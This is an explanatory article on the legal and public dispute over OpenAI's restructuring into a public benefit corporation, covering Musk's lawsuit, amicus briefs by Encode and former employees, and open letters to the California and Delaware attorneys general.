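# Watchdog campaigns against OpenAI and its 2025 subpoenas of nonprofit critics

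## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the dispute over changing it

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still heads its corporate structure. In December 2024 the company announced a restructuring that would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The original plan would have ended the charity's power to direct the business. Former employees, small watchdog groups and California charities campaigned against it with court briefs, letters to state attorneys general and a public dossier. During 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit brought against it by its co-founder Elon Musk to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the plan, which drew accusations of intimidation. It completed a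 revised version of the restructuring in October 2025.

### A charity with a company underneath

OpenAI's founders filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Three days later, OpenAI (2015) introduced the organization as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, and said that its backers had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had received far less than that, $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

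The certificate matters more than the announcement because it is legally binding. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which registered the charity in California, includes a copy. Under the certificate, OpenAI, Inc. has no stock, so nobody owns it. It exists only for charitable or educational purposes, not for anyone's private gain, and its specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes, and if the charity dissolves, any remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government.

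OpenAI has since reworded the purpose. The current articles, which critics quote in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, commit the charity "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". By artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI means an AI system that works largely on its own and does most jobs of economic value better than people can.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. They estimated that building AGI would cost roughly $10 billion. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that would employ most of the staff and could take investors' money. The charity's board would control it. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their own returns. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those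 who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

The partnership also capped each investor's return at a negotiated maximum, with anything above it going to the charity. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the sum invested. In the example TechCrunch used when the news broke, someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The charity would get nothing from that stake unless it earned more than $1 billion; if it earned $1.5 billion, the charity would get $500 million. People understandably complained that the cap was a limit in name only, and TechCrunch suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 would have been enough.

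The figure of 100 doesn't represent the company as a whole, though, because OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not part of the first round. The cap may also not have been fixed. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it roughly every four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the post appeared, so the reported increase needs confirmation.

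In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations argued that the charity's share of OpenAI's profits would be worth very little for the foreseeable future. By their reading, Microsoft's later $10 billion investment entitled it to as much as 75% of profits until it had recouped its money, and the charity would receive nothing for years and then no more than 2%. OpenAI had told the public in 2019 that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff. Both claims can be true, because the charity's residual share would be worth little if OpenAI became merely a very large company, but an enormous amount if AGI arrived and was as profitable as the founders hoped.

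Nonprofit control was seriously tested only once, in November 2023, when the charity's board removed Altman as chief executive. Almost all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and he returned within days. The board was then reshaped. The petitioners took this as proof that people with money at stake could overrule the charity. OpenAI says that the staff acted out of loyalty to the mission and that the board came out stronger, with new independent directors and a tighter conflict-of-interest policy. According to Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, investors told Altman that they did not want a nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk again.

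### What the restructuring would have changed

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to meet that demand, writing that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale of capital it now needed, expected ordinary shares. The for-profit arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would exchange its existing interest for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The charity would be very rich but would no longer direct the development of AGI.

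A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors, under Delaware law, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a PBC. Musk's AI company, xAI, began as one under Nevada law in 2023 but no longer had that status by May 2024. OpenAI's named benefit would be its existing mission.

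Critics object to the word "balance". The 2019 partnership's operating agreement gave the mission precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Frazier (2025) points out in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that a PBC may consider a broad set of interests, including those of investors. The public cannot enforce the balancing, since Delaware law gives that right to shareholders with a large enough holding. OpenAI described the old arrangement as a defect because it did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The plan's opponents saw that restriction as the reason for having a charity in charge.

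OpenAI said in court papers that investors in its most recent funding rounds had insisted on the right to back out if it failed to simplify its structure. Some could withdraw their funding commitments, and others could reclaim their investment with interest.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) changed its plan so that the charity would keep control of the for-profit arm and also become a large shareholder in it. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC. The board attributed the change to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and Fortune (2025) reported it as a reversal. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap and give everyone ordinary stock. In a letter to staff, Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

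Ten days later, the company's lawyers described the plan more fully to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The charity alone would appoint the PBC's directors, and it could remove them at any time for any reason. It would also have to consent to a sale of the company or a change in its mission. The lawyers added that it was "just not true" that OpenAI was considering converting to a for-profit entity or proposing to end the charity's control. That was a fair description of the plan as of 15 May, but the petitioners had written on 9 April, when the December text was the only plan OpenAI had published.

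The revision resolved less of the dispute than it seemed to. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped lead the opposition, told Frazier that it had "little impact" on his concerns, because OpenAI would lose its legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit. OpenAI replied that the charity's control would serve the same purpose, because directors whom a mission-bound charity can remove at will have good reason to respect the mission. The strength of this argument depends on how willing the charity's board would be to use its powers, and the events of 2023 give grounds for doubt. When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the charity, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's board and held 26% of its shares.

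### Charitable purpose and the attorneys general

A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, which is the aim written into its founding documents. In American states, the attorney general enforces this rule. A charity has no shareholders to complain, and its beneficiaries are the public at large (in OpenAI's case, all of humanity), whose ordinary members usually have no right to sue.

Two state attorneys general had authority over OpenAI. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware supervises charities incorporated in that state, and Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his, where OpenAI has its headquarters and does most of its work. The petitioners relied on a 1967 California case, *Lynch v. Spilman*, for the rule that everything a charitable corporation owns is dedicated to charity. They also cited the conversions of nonprofit health insurers and hospitals into for-profit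 businesses in the 1990s, when California regulators made them fund independent foundations with the full value of their assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the rulings on those conversions rested on statutes specific to health facilities.

The exchange over precedent reflected a deeper disagreement about what OpenAI's charitable assets are. The petitioners counted the technology, the staff's work and the power to decide how AGI is built. On that view, handing control to a corporate board gives away the most valuable thing the charity has, and no amount of stock could make up for it. The company's lawyers defined the assets mainly as the charity's financial stake in the for-profit arm. They argued that the charity had received that stake in 2019 at a fair price, based on an independent valuation, and that nobody had diverted it since. If they are right, an attorney general need only check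 that the charity gets enough stock.

A spokesperson for Jennings told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that state intervention at the level of a corporate charter "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Jennings hired an outside law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help in the talks with OpenAI. Frazier thinks state attorneys general lack the resources for this kind of work and would prefer a federal charter for leading AI companies. No such charter existed in 2025, so anyone who wanted to stop the restructuring had to persuade Bonta, Jennings or a judge.

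### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded xAI, a direct competitor, in March 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. By November, the federal case had grown to 26 claims, with Microsoft among the defendants and xAI among the plaintiffs.

Musk's central claim concerned his donations of more than $44 million. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had solicited the money by promising that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and had then used it to build a large for-profit company. If the gifts created a charitable trust, OpenAI was not free to redirect them. The claim also gave Musk a way around the limits on who may sue, since a donor who sets up a trust can have standing to defend it.

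In late November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to block any step towards conversion until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) gives her reasons. There was no contract or gift document, only emails. In one from September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit. The judge found the question of who would win "a toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction.

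She took the underlying complaint seriously. If a trust did exist, she wrote, the public would suffer "significant and irreparable harm" from paying for a nonprofit's conversion into a business, and she offered a fast trial on that claim alone. Michael Dorff, a corporate law specialist at UCLA, called the ruling "a big win" for Musk. Directors who went ahead with a conversion that a court later found illegal could be personally liable, and that risk remained while a trial was pending.

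On 10 February 2025, while the judge was still considering the motion, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for all of the charity's assets, on behalf of a group of investors that included xAI. Musk later said that he would drop the bid if OpenAI dropped its conversion. The board unanimously rejected the bid within days. As Meyer noted, the offer still put a public price on the charity's holdings, and an attorney general could ask why the charity should accept less in the restructuring. The judge observed that Musk's offer to buy the assets undermined his own argument that any transfer of them would cause irreparable harm.

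OpenAI countersued on 9 April 2025, accusing Musk of a campaign of harassment through press attacks, posts to his more than 200 million followers on X, a pretextual demand for corporate records, repeated lawsuits and a "sham bid" (OpenAI, 2025). Its most concrete evidence concerns the bid. According to OpenAI, the letter came with no proof of financing, and none of the investors had examined the business. One of them, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed $5 million, and suggested that the aim was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI. The company also traced the price to a joke about a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. ABC News reported in *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk in legal dispute over ChatGPT maker's business ambitions* that the legal grounds were unfair competition and interference with OpenAI's business relationships.

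Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims, and on 12 August 2025 she declined. The ruling meant only that the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, but it kept the bid and the alleged campaign in the case, along with the question of who else had been helping Musk. The trial was then scheduled for 16 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* (2025), but it took place in April and May.

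OpenAI already tended to see its critics that way. In its May letter to Bonta, it wrote that positions in the charities' petition "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Musk and the petitioners did both argue that OpenAI was betraying a charitable trust, but people can make the same argument without working together.

### Briefs, discovery, subpoenas and the groups

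Critics of the restructuring entered the case voluntarily by filing amicus, or "friend of the court", briefs, which let people who are not parties to a lawsuit ask the judge to consider a fact or an argument.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side may demand evidence from the other and from outsiders, if it bears on the claims or defences in the case. A non-party subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony from an outsider, which a party's lawyers can usually issue without asking the judge first. The recipient can object, and a court decides if the two sides cannot agree. OpenAI sent one of these subpoenas to Meta. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* that Musk had approached Meta's chief executive about financing the bid, and that OpenAI wanted Meta's correspondence about it. Meta replied that it had never joined the bid and that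 the request was too burdensome.

Unlike Meta, most of the organisations that campaigned against the restructuring do not have a large legal department. They vary considerably in size and in their usual work.

| Group | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Three full-time staff in autumn 2025 | AI policy group with roots in youth activism; lobbies for AI safety laws, including California's SB 53 |
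| The Midas Project | Very small; run by its founder, Tyler Johnston | Watchdog that checks AI companies' conduct against their promises |
| Tech Oversight Project | Small advocacy team | Campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Very small; founded by the lawyer Tyler Whitmer | Uses legal advocacy to reduce risks from new technology |
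| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Small coalition | Presses for OpenAI to honour its obligations as a charity |
| Ekō | Millions of online supporters worldwide | Campaigns against corporate abuses; formerly SumOfUs |
| San Francisco Foundation | Community foundation with more than $1 billion in assets | Makes grants in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Future of Life Institute | A few dozen staff | Works to reduce extreme risks from technology, above all AI |

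The Future of Life Institute had a publicly known tie to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. In March 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Musk signed the letter. In its counterclaims, OpenAI lists his support for the pause among his attacks and calls it an attempt to stall OpenAI while he caught up.

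## The court briefs by Encode and twelve former employees

Encode asked for permission to file an amicus brief in Musk v. Altman on 27 December 2024, the day after OpenAI published its restructuring plan. The date comes from the court's stamp on Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). In a press release dated 29 December, Encode (2024) said it had filed the brief "today", but the stamp is more reliable.

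An outsider usually needs the judge's permission to file an amicus brief. Musk's side consented to Encode's request, while OpenAI and Microsoft refused. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed the brief anyway, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a forum post analyzing the court papers. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of LASST, signed the brief as Encode's lawyer.

Encode supported Musk's request that the judge halt the restructuring, but took no position on the antitrust complaints in the same motion.

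### Encode's public-interest argument

A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers who is likely to win, whether waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm, how the hardships to each party compare, and what the public interest requires. Encode had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman had promised Musk, so it wrote about the public interest.

Encode's brief began with the importance of AI safety to the public. Altman had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 Pew survey, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% said they were more excited than concerned. Encode needed a legal argument that people would feel safer with a charity in charge of AI, because figures like these establish only that people worry about it.

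The argument was about directors' duties. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's supreme court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. Directors of a PBC only have to balance such goals against other interests, and under Delaware's statute those goals create no duty to the public. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles on its website, says that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Encode wrote that this duty would "evaporate". This is slightly overstated, because the charity would have survived and its directors would still have owed the duty. But they would have managed only a shareholding and a grants programme, with no power over how the company built AGI.

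Encode then named two safeguards that it expected to disappear. One is a charter promise often called the "merge-and-assist" clause. If another safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. Encode asked how a company that must seek a return for investors could legally do that. A PBC has some room to put its mission first, so the law might not forbid it outright, but shareholders would have strong reason to object and sue.

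The other safeguard was the board's power to wipe out investors' stakes. In a text message from October 2022, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI itself had published the message two weeks before Encode's filing, as part of its public argument with Musk. This is the most persuasive evidence in the brief, because Altman had described a specific emergency power meant for safety, and the charity could not have kept that power over a company it no longer controlled.

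Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI is a charitable asset that the charity should not sell at any price. OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". If both statements are right, it is hard to see what sum could compensate the charity for giving up control. But the argument depends on OpenAI's forecasts, and someone who thinks they are exaggerated could reasonably put a price on control.

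Two computer scientists endorsed the filing in Encode's press release. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, objected that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit and now wanted to discard its promises because they had become inconvenient. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said the board was giving up its ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it "its own reason for existing".

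Encode also told the court that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief, and that only Encode and its own lawyers had contributed money intended to fund it. The disclosure rules out Musk paying for the brief, but it does not cover Encode's general budget. OpenAI later cited the brief when it defended its subpoena to the group.

The judge denied the injunction in March. *A different take* quotes her as holding that the remaining factors, including the public interest, were "derivative of, and dependent on" whether Musk was likely to win, which she had called a toss-up. Encode could therefore be right about both AI safety and Delaware law without changing the result.

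### Delaware's filing

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, filed a separate amicus brief at about the same time. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on 2 January that Jennings had told the court she was reviewing the restructuring. The review had begun by October 2024, so it was not a response to Encode, and it lasted more than a year.

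According to *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025), Musk's lawyers welcomed the investigation but argued that Delaware had already neglected its job as a regulator and could not protect the plaintiffs' interests in any case. The judge accepted Jennings's brief as well. Unlike Encode or Musk, Jennings could enforce the charity's purpose whatever Musk's emails turned out to mean.

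### What the former employees told the court

On 11 April 2025, two days after OpenAI countersued Musk, twelve former employees asked the court for permission to file their own brief. They were Todor Markov, Rosemary Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger, Steven Adler, Richard Ngo, Jeffrey Wu, Neil Chowdhury, Carroll Wainwright and Girish Sastry. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Goldman (2025) noted in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that most had held jobs in AI safety, alignment research or policy. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them.

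The former employees, unlike Encode, could describe what OpenAI's leaders had said inside the company. According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*, they wrote that executives had repeatedly stressed that the nonprofit's oversight was crucial to OpenAI's strategy. In one example, recounted in All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition*, Altman told staff at an all-hands meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's governance was of the highest importance in putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term profit.

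Altman had made a similar point in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes his statement that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

The former employees added that recruiters and staff had commonly presented nonprofit control to candidates as a reason to choose OpenAI over Google or Anthropic, and that some people who worried about AI safety had turned down competing offers because of it. They said they had given years of work because of a promise about the nonprofit, much as Musk said he had given money. In their filing, quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, they argued that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders".

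The former employees concluded from these promises that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role. Like Encode, they relied on the merge-and-assist clause, but they emphasized incentives more than legal duties. They argued that shareholders in control of a company that was losing the race to AGI would want it to catch up, "potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". OpenAI could then no longer credibly promise to stop and help the leader.

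This argument is incomplete because OpenAI's founding documents commit the charity to the goal of AI benefiting the public, and controlling a for-profit company is a means to that goal. A board could decide in good faith that another means would work better. OpenAI made this kind of argument for the restructuring when it said that new investment would leave the charity far richer.

The leaders' statements to their staff help fill the gap, because they are evidence that OpenAI itself had regarded control as essential, not one option among several. Money is also a poor substitute for control if the danger lies in OpenAI's own products. A charity with billions of dollars for health care and education, but no control over the company, couldn't stop it from releasing an unsafe model.

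### Todor Markov's declaration

Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, attached a three-page declaration that went well beyond the joint argument. It concerned agreements never to disparage the company, which OpenAI had required departing staff to sign to keep equity they had already earned. Altman at first denied knowing about the practice, and documents with his signature later emerged. Markov wrote that the episode had led him to see Altman as "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees".

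He inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important matters, including his commitment to the charter. He wrote that the charter had been "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and that the restructuring plan had strengthened his view.

The signed documents are good evidence about the exit agreements but much weaker evidence about the charter, because someone can mislead staff about a contract and still believe in the organisation's mission. Markov's view is also in tension with the joint brief. His co-signatories described commitments that people inside OpenAI treated as binding, while Markov thought the charter had provided "no real check" on the company's growth. Both accounts could be true if the staff were sincere but the leadership was not.

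Markov worked for an OpenAI competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It told reporters that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same". It said the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and xAI.

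The reply did not answer the former employees' objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control of the business, not that it would close. Under the December plan, it would have lost that control. Jennings's office later described the plan the same way, writing in *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (Delaware News, 2025) that OpenAI had first proposed to "remove the current nonprofit entity from overseeing the for-profit activities".

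The comparison with other companies helps the critics more than it helps OpenAI. Anthropic is a PBC that no charity controls. When OpenAI said in April that it would have the same structure, it conceded that it would give up nonprofit control, which was the subject of the brief. After OpenAI revised its plan in May, Fortune observed that it would be unique among such companies because a nonprofit's board would still control it. The comparison with xAI was also out of date, since that company had already dropped its PBC status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* suggests that it did so without publicity, so OpenAI may not have known.

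OpenAI's remark about where the former employees worked was partly fair, because someone who has joined a public benefit corporation can't easily object to such corporations in general. But these signatories objected to a charity giving up control it already had, and Anthropic had never been under a charity's control.

OpenAI did not make the commitment that would have answered the brief until May, when it wrote to California's attorney general that its board had decided "this month" to keep the nonprofit in control (OpenAI, 2025).

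### Supporting Musk's case without supporting Musk

News reports generally presented the twelve former employees as backing Musk, and legally they were, since they offered their brief in support of his arguments. Markov objected, writing on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and was about the public interest.

An amicus brief has to be filed in someone else's lawsuit, and Musk's was the only one that could stop the restructuring. The group wanted the nonprofit to stay in control, whether or not they thought well of him. Less than two weeks later, some of them signed an open letter making the same argument directly to the attorneys general, who could act without Musk.

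### Why the judge refused the former employees

Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief on 1 May 2025, in a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025). She wrote that the brief contained factual assertions and that it "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she needed to resolve.

By April the judge had already ruled on the injunction and was considering motions by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss Musk's claims. Such a motion tests only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who served as the former employees' local counsel, likewise wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) that the order did not decide whether fraud or a breach of contract had occurred. Testimony about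 a meeting in 2020, however accurate, could not help resolve the motions.

The judge did not find the former employees' account false or unreliable. In the same footnote, she refused OpenAI's request to take notice of papers from Musk's abandoned state lawsuit because they did not help her either. She let several of Musk's claims proceed, including one for fraud. She wrote that Musk had adequately alleged that the defendants promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit to obtain his contributions. The former employees said something similar had happened to them.

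Readers of *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued about why the judge had accepted Encode's brief but not the former employees'. One commenter thought that Encode had offered a perspective missing from the case, while the former employees were trying to get around the rules of evidence. The post's author replied that Encode's brief was also full of facts, such as opinion polls, and wondered whether all the parties had agreed to it. Encode's own motion shows that they had not. Another commenter gave the most likely explanation, which is that the two briefs addressed different motions. The public interest is part of the test for an injunction, and a judge may look at facts when applying that test, but neither is true of a motion to dismiss.

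Even at a later stage, the former employees' account would have been limited evidence for Musk. His claims depended on what OpenAI had promised him and whether he had relied on those promises. In the May order, the judge dismissed his false advertising claim partly because he had helped write the public statements he said had misled him. Recruiters' statements to a job candidate years later could show how OpenAI spoke about its structure, but not why Musk gave it money.

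Such evidence should properly come from a witness under oath, whom the other side can question. One of the twelve appears to have testified in this way when the case came to trial in 2026. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, evidently the Rosemary Campbell of the brief. According to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, she testified that OpenAI's mission had attracted her and that the company had shifted from research towards commercial products while she was there. She said she left after learning that it would dissolve her team, which worked on preparing for AGI. Under cross-examination she acknowledged that commercial AI products required huge amounts of computing power, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

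## The open letters to attorneys general and to OpenAI

During 2025, OpenAI's critics increasingly took their arguments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because these officials could block the restructuring even if Musk failed to prove that OpenAI's founders had promised him anything.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had described some of California's powers in an earlier letter to Bonta, sent after the board crisis of November 2023. The attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. Dissolution was unlikely, but in 2025 even a slow investigation could hurt OpenAI. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, was leading a $40 billion funding round, and NBC DFW reported that OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion of that money if it did not restructure by 31 December.

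Musk also asked Bonta's office to join his lawsuit. The office declined in April because it did not see how the suit served the public interest, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Other critics who wanted Bonta to act had good reason to approach him separately.

### The California charities' petition

On 29 January 2025 a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation and another nonprofit, LatinoProsperity, asked Bonta for immediate legal action. It announced the request in the foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025). On 9 April it followed with a 29-page petition, which Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond. The coalition, which later called itself EyesOnOpenAI,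 had about 60 members, including large foundations, trade unions and community groups, few of which specialised in AI.

The petitioners claimed that OpenAI had already broken the law. In 2019 it had moved its staff, research and computing resources into the for-profit arm. The petitioners accepted that this was technically permissible only because the charity's board controlled the new company. They thought the events of November 2023 had shown that the board's control was nominal.

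The petitioners also objected to a change in the charity's stated purpose. The original certificate said that OpenAI would seek to open source its technology "for the public benefit when applicable", and the company later removed that commitment. The petitioners called this an illegal diversion of money donated under the old wording. But they conceded that open-source AI raises genuine concerns, so a board could have dropped the commitment for safety reasons. Their claim therefore depends on proving that the motive was profit. OpenAI's lawyers did not address the claim when they replied in May.

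The San Francisco Foundation and its allies asked Bonta to investigate using forensic accounting and then to sue. They wanted a court to halt the restructuring until someone had valued the charity's assets, including its right to control the business. They said the valuation should be at least $97.4 billion, the amount of Musk's bid, and that the assets should go to charities independent of OpenAI.

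The coalition sometimes used much higher figures. Its January announcement mentioned estimates of up to $157 billion, and in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the foundation's chief executive, Fred Blackwell, spoke of more than $300 billion in nonprofit assets. These numbers match investors' valuations of the whole company, including the investors' own share. The $97.4 billion floor is more defensible because Musk's group had offered that sum for the charity's assets alone, although OpenAI considered the offer a sham.

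The coalition's press release asked Bonta to make OpenAI transfer the *value* of the assets. That would have made other charities very rich, but it could also have left no charity in charge of OpenAI's business. When the restructuring closed in October, neither had happened. The OpenAI Foundation was worth about $130 billion, well above the floor, but it kept the money, and its board largely overlapped with the company's. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation described the two as "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

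### The Not For Private Gain letter

A second group, Not For Private Gain, cared more about who controlled OpenAI than about the value of the charity's assets. It took its name from a phrase in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, and its lead authors included Nathan Calvin of Encode. Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April and published the letter six days later.

The group first distinguished OpenAI's purpose from its business. The articles commit the charity to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, but they don't require OpenAI to build it. According to the company's charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach that outcome. Greg Brockman similarly said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If so, a plan that helps OpenAI win the race to AGI does not necessarily serve its charitable purpose.

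The group then listed six safeguards, mostly from OpenAI's statements. OpenAI had announced nonprofit control, profit caps and limits on directors' financial interests when it created the for-profit arm in 2019. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Altman added that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The sixth safeguard was the charter's merge-and-assist clause. The table gives the group's assessment of each, including its May update after OpenAI revised its plan.

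| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable purpose comes before profit | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Cap on investors' profits, with the excess going to the charity | Yes | Rumoured no | No |
| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
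| AGI belongs to the charity | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| Merge-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two rows contain most of the legal argument. The group relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware case that Encode had cited in court. Under that ruling, a charity has no legal power to take an action that clearly threatens its purpose, even if directors with no personal stake approved it. An attorney general can enforce this rule against a charity, but in a PBC enforcement falls to the shareholders, who, the group pointed out, have strong financial reasons to favour profit.

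Ownership of AGI mattered because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no rights to it. If OpenAI built AGI, the charity could subsidise access or hand control to a government body. Under the new plan, the PBC and its investors would presumably own it. The evidence for the other rows is thinner. OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would have an independent board or keep the merge-and-assist promise, so the group could only ask the attorneys general to find out.

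### Why no sale price would be enough

OpenAI promised a fair valuation, but the group replied that fairness was not the main question, because a charity has to use its assets for its own purpose, not for good causes in general. It compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work. It also argued that the charity could not use the proceeds to buy back the same influence over AGI, since nobody was selling a comparable position.

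This argument is less speculative than the one in Encode's court brief, which relied on OpenAI's predictions about how important AGI would be. A charity that exists to make a technology safe can't do that by funding schools, even if the technology turns out to be less important than its developers expect. OpenAI could have answered that the charity might spend its money on AI safety, but it had not proposed this as the charity's main work. Even if it had, a charity that funds outside research would have much less influence than one that controls a leading developer.

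The group also pointed out that OpenAI described the new shares as an exchange for the charity's existing economic interest, to which the charity was already entitled. The published plan put no price on the charity's control of the business, so the charity might have given up that control for free.

### Competition, questions and demands

OpenAI's main public justification was that it needed ordinary shares to compete for money and staff. The group answered that this would serve the mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI, rather than a competitor, building AGI. It doubted this because of OpenAI's record, including reports of rushed safety testing and a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on AGI safety. It added that if the aim was to build AGI before China, OpenAI could offer its resources to another American company or to the US government.

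These examples also weaken the group's own case, because they happened while the charity was in control. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, who signed the letter, drew a different lesson. He told NBC DFW in a statement that if OpenAI behaved this way under nominal nonprofit oversight, it would be "terrifying" to see the company without any. But that oversight didn't prevent the behaviour, so it can't be worth very much unless someone strengthens it.

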